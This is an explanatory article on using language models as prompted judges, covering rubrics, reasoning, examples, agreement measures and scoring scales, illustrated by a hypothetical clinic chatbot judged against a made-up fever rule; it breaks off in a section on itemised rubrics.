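# Prompting language models to judge: rubrics, reasoning and examples, and what a prompt cannot supply

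## What a prompted judge is and how its verdicts are checked

A prompted judge is a language model that grades or compares pieces of text by following instructions in its prompt, the text it receives as input. It isn't retrained for the task, so its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its output, stay the same. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. They use it mostly on outputs that have no single right wording, such as chatbot replies, summaries and stories. Human raters are slow and expensive for such material, and older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes the output good or bad.

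The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

### The judge and its prompt

In a hypothetical example, a children's clinic runs a chatbot for parents and has a rule that any baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more must see a doctor the same day. (The rule is made up for this example and is not medical advice.) A mother writes that her seven-week-old has a temperature of 38.4 °C and is feeding a little less than usual, and she asks what to do. The chatbot replies that fevers are common in babies, that she should offer feeds often and dress the baby lightly, and that she should ring a doctor if the fever lasts more than two days.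 The reply is friendly and clear, but a judge should reject it because it is dangerous by the clinic's rule.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a language model's probability function applied to an input combined with a context. Writing out the parts of the context gives:

ŷ = arg max p(y | I, R, D, x; θ), over all y in Y

Here x is the output to judge, along with the message it answers. I is the instruction, R the rubric (the written standard) and D the demonstrations (graded examples). Y is the set of verdicts the prompt allows, θ is the model's frozen weights, and p is the probability the model assigns to a verdict y as the continuation of the prompt. The judge's verdict ŷ is the most probable one. Prompting can change only what is between the bar and the semicolon. Anything else the judge needs, such as knowledge of fevers in small babies,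 has to be in θ already.

A bare prompt leaves R and D empty:

> Below are a parent's message and a chatbot's reply to it. Is the reply acceptable? Answer "accept" or "reject". {message} {reply}

Each of the common devices adds some text to it.

| Device | Text added to the bare prompt |
|---|---|
| Rubric | "Accept the reply only if it meets all of these criteria: (1) it sends a baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more to a doctor the same day; (2) it gives no dose of any medicine; (3) a parent without medical training can follow it." |
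| Chain-of-thought | "Before your verdict, write out what the reply tells the parent to do and whether that suits a baby of this age." |
| Demonstration | "Example: the parent of a ten-week-old with 38.6 °C got the reply 'Keep her cool and see how she is in the morning.' Verdict: reject, because the baby had to see a doctor that day." |
| Reference answer | "A nurse at the clinic answered the same message: 'At seven weeks, 38.4 °C means she needs to see a doctor today. Please call us now.' Compare the reply with this answer." |

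The rubric, the demonstration and the reference answer all carry the clinic's rule into the prompt, though only the rubric states it in general form. The reference answer is one more input that the verdict is conditioned on. The request for reasoning, by contrast, adds no fact about fevers. The model first writes some reasoning z, then chooses the verdict y that maximises p(y | I, R, D, x, z; θ), so the judge in effect lengthens its own prompt with material drawn from its weights.

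Most judge prompts in real use contain more guidance than the one above. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists half a dozen qualities to consider, including relevance and depth, and asks for a short explanation before the verdict, so it already includes a basic rubric and a little chain-of-thought. In an experiment, the reported gain from "adding a rubric" may therefore be the gain from replacing a basic rubric with a fuller one.

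### Scoring one output or comparing two

The set Y determines the kind of judgement the model makes. In scoring, x holds one output, and the verdict is a number or a plain accept or reject. In comparing, x holds two outputs, and the verdict is the better one or, in most versions, a tie. Gu and colleagues also describe a version with two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". The clinic would need that version because, if two replies both tell the mother to wait two days, an ordinary comparison can still pick one as the better reply.

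Gu and colleagues cite evidence that judges agree with humans more on comparisons than on scores. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so each question takes 15 comparisons for six chatbots and 190 for twenty. A verdict may also depend on which output comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts matched. Scoring avoids both problems, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between outputs and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than preferences when the judge model changes. In their own data, though, preferences derived from GPT-4's single scores agreed with human votes on the opening questions 85% of the time, excluding ties, the same rate as its direct comparisons.

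### Measures of agreement

Researchers check a judge by giving it outputs that people have already graded and measuring how well the two sets of verdicts match. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's verdict equals the correct label. When the label is only a person's opinion, the same calculation is called raw or exact agreement. It is simple to interpret but easily inflated, because two raters who accept nearly everything will often agree whether or not they read the text.

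Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the agreement expected if both raters gave verdicts at random, each at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a nurse and the judge each grade 100 of the chatbot's replies. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 replies, so pₒ is 0.80. Each accepts 70 replies in all, so by chance they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time, which makes pₑ 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) got similar figures from real data when they compared their own annotators with a consensus labelling on yes/no questions, with 81% agreement and a kappa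 of 0.51.

If the judge and the nurse instead both accept 80 replies, each alone accepts another 10, and they never reject the same one, raw agreement is still 80%. But chance agreement is now 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. The judge accepts every reply that the nurse rejects. This is the failure to worry about for a clinic whose chatbot is usually right, and raw agreement does not show it.

When the verdicts are scores on a scale, researchers often report a correlation instead. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures whether the judge and the humans put the outputs in the same order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Pearson's correlation measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. A constant offset changes neither measure. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) describe a judge that always scores 0.3 points below humans on a scale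 from 0 to 1. Its correlation can be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. They tested 54 judges on answers that people had graded against a known correct answer. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human consensus, and nine of those then failed a test based on kappa. An offset does no harm when the scores are only used to rank chatbots, but it matters a great deal if the clinic blocks every reply below a cut-off.

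On a rating scale, exact agreement can understate how close two ratings are, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge giving a five-level score matched the experts' combined label exactly on only 66.7% of items, but the weighted kappa was 0.84.

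Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of raters and can weight disagreements by their size, so it suits panels of human annotators. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 10 people rate each sentence for sentiment and 15 rate each for toxicity. Alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity.

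### The MT-Bench result, looked at closely

MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the 80% figure, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of these answers. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random voting. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart, so the overall agreement rate partly reflects how many easy pairs the sample contained.

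In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 newer judges on the same benchmark. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, and a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but ties probably explain much of it. Their raw figure excludes items that humans called a tie, and with two evenly used options, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Zheng and colleagues' 66% agreement, which includes ties, gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one in three. The kappa of 0.48 therefore seems to reflect a harder task, in which the judge must also recognise when two answers are equally good, more than it corrects the 85% for chance.

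A more serious limit is that a judge's result on one benchmark does not carry over to another. Norman and colleagues also ran their judges on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct rather than which one people prefer. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 84% raw agreement on MT-Bench to 66% on JudgeBench, and from fifth place to twentieth. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 96%. These judges score nearly the same on general chat, and high agreement there is poor evidence of how well a judge will assess answers about fevers.

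### Why repeatable verdicts need not be correct

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, because the most probable verdict stays the same as long as the weights and the prompt do. A repeat test mostly measures the randomness in how the software chooses each word. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, the setting that always takes the most likely next word, and as few as 70% at temperature 1.

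In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured both how consistently two judges scored replies and how well their scores matched human ones. Nine people scored 300 replies from a small, weak model on a scale from 0 to 100, and the judges scored each reply three times with the same rubric. Llama-3-8B gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the replies, but its correlation with the human average was only 0.275, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical scores less often (92.3%) and had a slightly higher correlation (0.340). The humans' scores correlated with each other at 0.967, so vague labels can't explain the judges' low correlations. Both judges are small and old by now, and stronger ones would surely come closer to the humans. But newer models can also be consistent and biased. Among the 21 judges of Norman and colleagues, Qwen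 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts at rates above 0.95 while markedly favouring answers because of their position. Averaging several runs doesn't help with such errors, because every run shares them.

Even a judge that agrees with human labels can do so for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges blind to the quality being measured still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. In the clinic's case, if the replies the nurses accepted tended to be well written, a judge that merely preferred good writing would score fairly well, but it would also pass the reply about the seven-week-old.

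### What disagreement among humans does to the check

All of these checks compare the judge with human labels, but humans disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The judge matched the most common label more often when human agreement was higher. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar pattern using a seven-point scale. On toxicity, where people agreed less, 83% of their judge designs differed from the human average by more than half a point per item, compared with 3% on sentiment.

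When humans disagree about an item, a judge that disagrees with one of them may not be wrong. It therefore makes sense to compare a judge's agreement with humans to humans' agreement with each other, though a judge can exceed that level. GPT-4 did so on MT-Bench, with 85% agreement against the humans' 81%. A judge can do this just by siding with the majority, since a randomly chosen person usually does too. Four of the judges that Han and colleagues tested agreed with the annotators unusually closely, compared with how closely the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether these judges have better judgement or oversimplify hard cases, and agreement figures alone can't settle the question.

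A judge can also fall short on items where humans agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge labels whether a model maintains, modifies, abandons or replaces a claim after a user disputes it. Judge and human reached a kappa of 0.52 and two humans reached 0.54, which suggests that the distinctions themselves are hard to apply. But on the items where both humans chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into "keep" and "drop" raised that to 85.2%, so the judge seems to make the finer distinctions differently from people who agree on them.

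Forcing raters to pick one answer causes part of the trouble. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that many items have more than one reasonable rating. Suppose the chatbot had told the mother to ring the clinic "today if you are at all worried". A nurse might find both "accept" and "reject" defensible but have to pick one because the form allows only one verdict. A judge may pick the other, which the usual check counts as an error. Guerdan and colleagues tried five commercial models as judges of toxicity and compared the usual check with one that lets raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. The judge selected using the usual check performed 34% worse than the one selected using their alternative.

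### How widely researchers use judges, and how seldom they check them

In *Order in the Evaluation Court*, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Language models extracted the data, and they agreed with human readers about whether a paper used a judge in 95% of a sample of 110. By 2025, more than 40% of the papers on dialogue generation used a judge. Of 3,334 papers on text generation, 433 used both a judge and human evaluation, and 254, or under 8% of the total, explicitly compared the two. Vaugrante and Hagendorff quote this percentage as a share of the papers that use a judge, but the total also includes papers that don't. The share among papers that use a judge must be higher, but it cannot exceed 59%, because there are at least 433 such papers. In the papers that compared the two, average correlations between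 judge and human evaluations ranged from about 0.35 to 0.71 depending on the criterion and the measure, with overall quality near the top and fluency near the bottom.

The human ratings used to check judges are often incomplete or poorly documented as well. Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers that used human evaluation of longer texts. Half of these papers also used a judge, and a fifth of that half used it to assess some qualities that no human had rated. Of the papers with more than one annotator, only 51% reported how well the annotators agreed. Unless a paper reports this agreement, readers can't tell whether a judge's kappa of 0.5 against the human labels is poor or about as good as the labels allow.

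## What a written rubric adds: criteria, score descriptions and scales

A rubric can change a verdict by changing which qualities of an output the judge assesses, or by moving the threshold the output must reach to earn a particular score.

Both matter for the reply about the seven-week-old. If the prompt asks only whether the reply is acceptable, the judge may consider its warmth, clarity and good sense, and the reply does well on all of them. Adding the criterion "gives the right urgency for the baby's age" directs the judge to the part that is wrong. The judge might still accept the reply, because it mentions ringing a doctor and a two-day wait could seem like ordinary advice about an older child. The clinic's full wording defines how much urgency is enough by requiring that a baby this young see a doctor the same day.

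Exam designers have a standard way to write this down. Item response theory separates how able a pupil is from how hard a question is, and Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply one of its models to judges:

P(Y ≥ k | q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − bₖ)))

Y is the score, and q is the quality of the output on whatever the judge is measuring. The threshold bₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and a is how sharply that chance rises around the threshold.

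An accept-or-reject verdict has only one threshold. Suppose it is 0 and a is 2, and the chatbot's reply rates 1.5 for manner but −1 for safety. A judge that attends to manner accepts the reply with probability 0.95, and a judge that attends to safety accepts it with probability 0.12. Raising the manner judge's threshold to 2 also lowers its chance of accepting the reply, to 0.27. But this makes the judge stricter about manner, not safety, so it now accepts a brusque, correct reply ("Take her to a doctor today") that rates −0.5 for manner less than 1% of the time, down from 27%.

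A rubric that changes what the judge attends to will reorder the outputs, which changes the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. If a rubric only shifts thresholds, the order and usually the correlation stay much the same, but the numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs can change a lot.

Choi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their own results. On text, the judges' quality estimates rose with human scores but at a different rate, which they interpret as the judges measuring the same quality on a different scale. On some image tasks, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose, so the judges were probably measuring something else. Their interpretation of the text results seems generous, since the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.2 to 0.5.

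### Criteria and score descriptions

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured what each part of a judge's prompt contributes. They used BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of task, such as tool use and reasoning, and has hand-written criteria for each test item. Their full prompt contained the criterion, a description of each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. They then removed parts of the prompt and, for each version, correlated the judge's scores, averaged over five runs, with human scores.

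| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered both judges' results more than removing the reference answer did. Removing both lowered GPT-4o's result by 0.179, far more than the sum of the two separate drops (0.103), and the gap was wider still for Llama (0.295 against 0.146). Each part makes up for much of the other's absence. This is unsurprising when the criteria are written for a single item, because they can contain some of the same facts as the reference answer. Some of the gain from the rubric may therefore come from information about the right answer, which a general standard would not supply.

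The judges' consistency barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha across GPT-4o's five runs was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.896 with neither part, even though GPT-4o agreed with people much less in the second case. Criteria made the scores somewhat more consistent on a second benchmark, EvalBiasBench, which pairs correct answers with ones designed to exploit judges' biases. GPT-4o had written these criteria to mark down the biased answers, and they raised alpha from 0.839 to 0.865 for GPT-4o and from 0.725 to 0.768 for Llama.

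Yamauchi and colleagues also kept the general criterion and removed only some of the score descriptions. Describing just scores 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five, perhaps because the two ends establish the scale's direction and range, and the judge can infer the rest. But correlation is a poor test of the middle descriptions because it ignores a constant offset. A clinic that blocks every reply scored below 4 needs the judge to apply the right standard for a 4, and this experiment doesn't show that it can do so without a description.

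### When the name of a criterion is enough

A year earlier, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) had found much smaller gains from detailed rubrics. It compared three prompts on eight datasets in which people had rated texts on a total of 34 criteria. The first prompt asked for a score for overall quality, the second named one criterion without defining it, and the third added the definition and score descriptions from the human raters' guidelines. No prompt included a reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 with the first prompt, 0.468 with the second and 0.469 with the third, so nearly all of the gain came from naming the criterion.

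The averages across judges differ a good deal by task and criterion:

| Material or criterion | Overall quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (The Next Chapter) | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Roscoe) | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Conversations (TopicalChat) | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Fluency | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
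| Insightfulness | 0.327 | 0.444 | 0.339 |

Models' training text covers fluency extensively, so defining it adds nothing. The story ratings include a criterion called "logicality", which most readers would take to mean sound argument. The raters' guidelines define it as how far the story obeys common sense, with a score of 1 for a story "full of absurd things". This definition corrects a likely misreading of the criterion. But definitions can also make judgments worse. On insightfulness, the judges agreed with people better when they had only the word. The largest gain, on harmlessness (0.749 to 0.928), probably rests on very few items, since a measure that uses no prompt, how predictable the text is to the model, reached a correlation of exactly 1.000 there.

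These results are easier to reconcile with those of Yamauchi and colleagues when comparing only prompts without a reference answer. Among these prompts, adding the full rubric raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.151 on BiGGen-Bench and GPT-4 Turbo's by 0.055 on the eight datasets. The BiGGen-Bench criteria are specific to particular items, so no model could guess them from a name, while many of the criteria in the eight datasets are familiar words that apply to any summary or conversation. Yamauchi and colleagues also didn't test a prompt that only named the criterion, so it is unknown how much of their gain a short label would have produced.

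By the same reasoning, the clinic's judge probably needs little help with the criterion "a parent without medical training can follow it". But the rubric does need to state the rule about three months and 38 °C, because if it said only "gives safe advice", the judge would apply whatever rule it had learned elsewhere.

A rubric doesn't help if the judge can't determine whether a criterion is met. For the logical correctness of solutions, the correlation with human scores was 0.68 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. Murugadoss and colleagues found that every judge except GPT-4 Turbo gave mostly high scores, even to solutions that people had marked as wrong. These models are old, and current ones solve far harder problems, but a criterion still helps only with errors the judge can detect.

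### Longer prompts and stricter judges

Early evidence suggested that long instructions could confuse weaker judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models check answers to trivia questions against reference answers, a task on which people almost always agree. Their four prompts ranged from 45 to 301 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest included guidelines and examples. As the prompts got longer, the three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, agreed with people slightly more, while the others agreed less.

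Thakur and colleagues also estimated leniency by assuming that a judge gets some share of verdicts right and marks the remaining answers "correct" with a fixed probability. That probability was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and above 0.5 for most of the rest, which suggests that judges tend to accept an answer when in doubt. But the judges that agreed best with people tended to make more false rejections, and a high probability doesn't mean that most of a judge's errors were false acceptances.

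Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran a much newer test with ten reasoning models and three levels of prompt detail. Their base prompt gives little more than the task and the output format. The short prompt adds fuller instructions and three or four examples. The long prompt adds detailed scoring guidance, a reasoning procedure and more examples, fourteen of them in the answer-checking task. Because the long prompt combines a rubric with reasoning steps and examples, its effects can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

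More detail in the prompt made almost no difference to ratings of sentence sentiment, where Krippendorff's alpha against the human ratings was 0.963 or 0.964 at every level of detail. For toxicity, more detail raised alpha from 0.910 to 0.941 and reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. People disagree more about toxicity, and where "somewhat toxic" ends is partly a convention that a prompt can spell out.

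One badly chosen scale accounts for much of the fall in bias. Without it, the bias falls only from 0.14 to 0.11. The fall in average error per sentence, from 0.68 to 0.50, is harder to attribute to that scale. Varying the level of detail changed the error by an average of 0.10 points without the scale, nearly as much as with it (0.12).

The third task was to check 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. The judges were given the correct answer to each question. Accuracy hardly changed, at 96.6% with the base prompt, 96.8% with the short one and 96.0% with the long one. Leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, fell from 81.3% to 73.3% and then to 52.4%.

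That share can fall because judges wrongly accept less or wrongly reject more, and multiplying out the published figures shows that both happened. Across 12,000 verdicts at each level, false acceptances fell by a quarter between the base and long prompts, from about 330 to 249, while false rejections tripled, from about 76 to 226. The judges seem to have applied a stricter threshold for acceptance, and they made slightly more errors in total.

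Whether the extra rejections are really errors depends on the labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 judge set-ups, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. When at least 90% of the set-ups agreed on an item, they took the majority verdict as the truth, and they settled the remaining 47 items by hand. On 429 items all the set-ups agreed, so no judge could be wrong there by definition, which props up the high average accuracy. All the recorded errors come from the other 171 items:

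| Items | Error | Base prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 with a label from the judges' majority | False acceptance | 33 | 20 |
| | False rejection | 14 | 139 |
| 47 with a label set by hand | False acceptance | 297 | 229 |
| | False rejection | 62 | 87 |

About 125 of the 150 extra false rejections fall on items where the label is the judges' own majority verdict. The long prompt may explain these rejections, because it requires the judge to verify the reasoning behind an answer and to mark the whole response false if it contains one critical error. A judge that follows this rule will reject a correct answer with a faulty derivation, and can then be outvoted by the two-thirds of set-ups that use shorter prompts. Some of these "errors" may therefore be correct applications of a different standard. On the items settled by hand, the long prompt produced 316 errors, against 359 for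 the base prompt.

The models also differed widely around the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra together made 54 errors with the base prompt and 154 with the long one, while the other eight models' combined errors fell from 352 to 321. Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient with every prompt, and about 97% of its errors were false acceptances each time. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that it favours answers from a model of its own family. Judges given the same written standard can evidently apply quite different thresholds. On average, changing the model shifted leniency by 23 points, compared with 18 for changing the prompt.

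They recommend minimal prompts. This makes sense when the judge has the correct answer and only needs to compare, or when the quality being judged is a familiar one, such as sentiment. It would be poor advice for the clinic, because its minimal prompt leaves out the rule that matters.

### The choice of scale

The bad scale in the toxicity task ran from −3 to 3. Judges using it overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average after conversion to the 1–7 scale, and in one case the choice of scale alone shifted the bias by 0.93 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this happens because zero looks like "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, the lowest score. If the judge gives it 0 instead, that converts to a 4, which the human raters' form describes as "moderately toxic". The same scale caused no trouble for sentiment, which does have a neutral midpoint. The overrating was smaller with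 longer prompts that explained the scores more clearly, so score descriptions may help to repair a confusing scale.

They also found slightly smaller errors with the finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100 (an average of 0.44 and 0.43 per sentence), than with 1–7 (0.51). Rounding must explain part of the difference, because the human score is an average over ten or fifteen people, such as 4.4, and a judge limited to whole numbers can't match it.

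Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, favoured a shorter scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and average model scores, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Unlike Pearson's correlation, this measure drops when one side scores consistently higher than the other. The result doesn't really contradict the advantage of finer scales, because raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 4.4 out of 5. The experiment therefore changed the range of the numbers but didn't make any scale coarser.

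The advantage of 0–5 is also small and uneven. The 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905), and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench (0.570 against 0.517). Each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The humans changed scales too, so it is hard to attribute the weak result for 0–10 to the model judges. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales, while agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10.

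A better-supported finding is that scores from different scales are not interchangeable on open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. A model's agreement with itself averaged 0.958 on moral choices but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B, a small model, reached only 0.479. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. But two studies of the same chatbots can still reach different results because one scores them out of 10 and the other out of 5.

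Choi and colleagues tested both the detail of the instructions and the scoring scale on conversations from TopicalChat. They made trivial changes to each prompt, such as a typo, a line break or a synonym, and measured how much the spread of quality within each score varied between versions. More detailed instructions usually reduced this variation. When GPT-4o rated how engaging replies were, the variation fell from 0.52 to 0.16, still above the acceptable range of under 0.1. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout's ratings of naturalness, for which the variation rose from 0.33 to 0.44.

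Their second measure, called marginal reliability, is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that is not just uncertainty in the estimates:

ρ = Var(q̂) / (Var(q̂) + E[σ²])

Here q̂ is the estimated quality of an output and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. Detailed instructions barely raised ρ overall. Replacing the original three-point scale with a five-point one raised ρ from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95, depending on the judge and criterion, and a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. Some improvement is unsurprising, because a score out of five carries more information than a score out of three. These results don't involve human ratings, so a high ρ doesn't show that a judge measures the right quality.

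### Criteria against the judge's own habits

A rubric can also list qualities that the judge should ignore. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow such instructions. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three ways, with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, trying to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored every version from 1 to 10. The prompt contained a rubric based on correctness and completeness, and explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language.

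Both judges still penalised essays for their language. Informal versions lost an average of 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. Non-native phrasing lowered scores by 1.35 and 0.90 points, and grammar mistakes by 0.60 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, most penalties were close to zero, and the only statistically significant one was 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics with Qwen.

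Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt fail to prevent the bias, but their experiment shows only that the instructions weren't enough for two open models that are now well behind the best. They didn't test a prompt without the instructions, which might have greatly reduced the penalties. Some of the remaining penalty may also be deserved, because an argument can lose precision when it is rewritten in slang. The researchers assigned the human scores themselves, and no independent grader confirmed that the rewritten essays were equally good.

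A math solution that ends in x = 4 is right whether the student writes "subtract 5 from both sides" or "u gotta subtract 5", and the judge can check it. An essay has no such answer to check, so the judge has to separate substance from style by itself. For the clinic, telling the judge to ignore how friendly a reply is would probably leave it with the same problem. Asking whether the reply sends the baby to a doctor the same day gives the judge something to look for that friendly wording can't supply.

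## One overall score or separate verdicts on each criterion

The judge can use the clinic's three criteria in two ways. With a holistic rubric, it reads all three and gives one verdict on the reply. With an itemised rubric, it gives a verdict on each criterion, and a rule outside the model combines them:

vᵢ = arg max p(v | I, rᵢ, x; θ), and then ŷ = f(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

Here rᵢ is a single criterion, vᵢ is the verdict on it, and f is the combining rule, for example a weighted sum. A holistic judge also trades the criteria off against each other, but the trade-off comes from the model's weights, so the clinic can't inspect or set it.

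The case for itemised rubrics depends on three claims: that a narrow question ("does the reply send the baby to a doctor the same day?") is easier than a broad one ("is the reply acceptable?"), that judges answer easier questions more accurately, and that the combined answers measure the overall quality the broad question was meant to capture. The last claim can fail even if the others hold, because a judge can be right about every criterion and still produce a misleading total.

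### How well judges answer narrow questions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 yes/no criteria. About two thirds of the criteria concerned research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and the rest concerned records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion and agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81), and the researchers then settled the disagreements. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on criteria that are met and on criteria that aren't, so a judge that always answers yes gets 50%.

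Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the judges on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding records, at 89.4%. The human labels averaged 94.5% and 90.5% when measured against the final labels. Strong models can therefore check a clear criterion about as well as a trained person. But the criteria were unusually clear, because the researchers had removed those that called for a subjective preference, depended on missing information or combined several conditions. The study also has no holistic verdicts for comparison, so it can't show that narrow questions get more accurate answers than broad ones.

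Some narrow questions are also hard to judge. On the reports, GPT-5.4 judged 95.1% of format criteria correctly but only 86.4% of logic criteria. Two common errors that Peng and colleagues found were accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Models also set different thresholds for the same yes/no criterion. When the prompt required explicit and complete satisfaction, accuracy on a sample of the coding criteria rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6.

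Some direct evidence shows that yes/no items can detect differences that a rating scale misses. Google Research compared the two on health answers from a model that received varying amounts of data about the user. As the data increased, the average rating barely changed, particularly when a model did the rating, while the average over yes/no items rose steadily. Automated judges' yes/no scores also tracked human ratings better. Part of this advantage may come from having more items, since an average over many yes/no answers can take more values than one rating out of five.

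### One call for each criterion, or one for all

An itemised judge can assess each criterion in a separate call to the model, or all of them in one batched call. Batching is cheaper, but an early verdict can influence the later ones. Human raters have the same weakness, called the halo effect, in which a good or bad first impression affects the scores on every criterion.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared overall scores with separate verdicts on each criterion, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Their data were student essays from three assignments and 250 model responses to detailed instructions. The essays had overall scores and scores on four or five criteria. Experts had given each model response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about the separate parts of the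 instruction.

The researchers computed each judge score as an average weighted by probability:

r = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to score sᵢ. A judge that gives 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3 thus scores 4.3. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that takes every pair of items and compares how often the judge and the humans put them in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders.

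On instruction-following, the results were:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| One call per question | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| One call per question, with three examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
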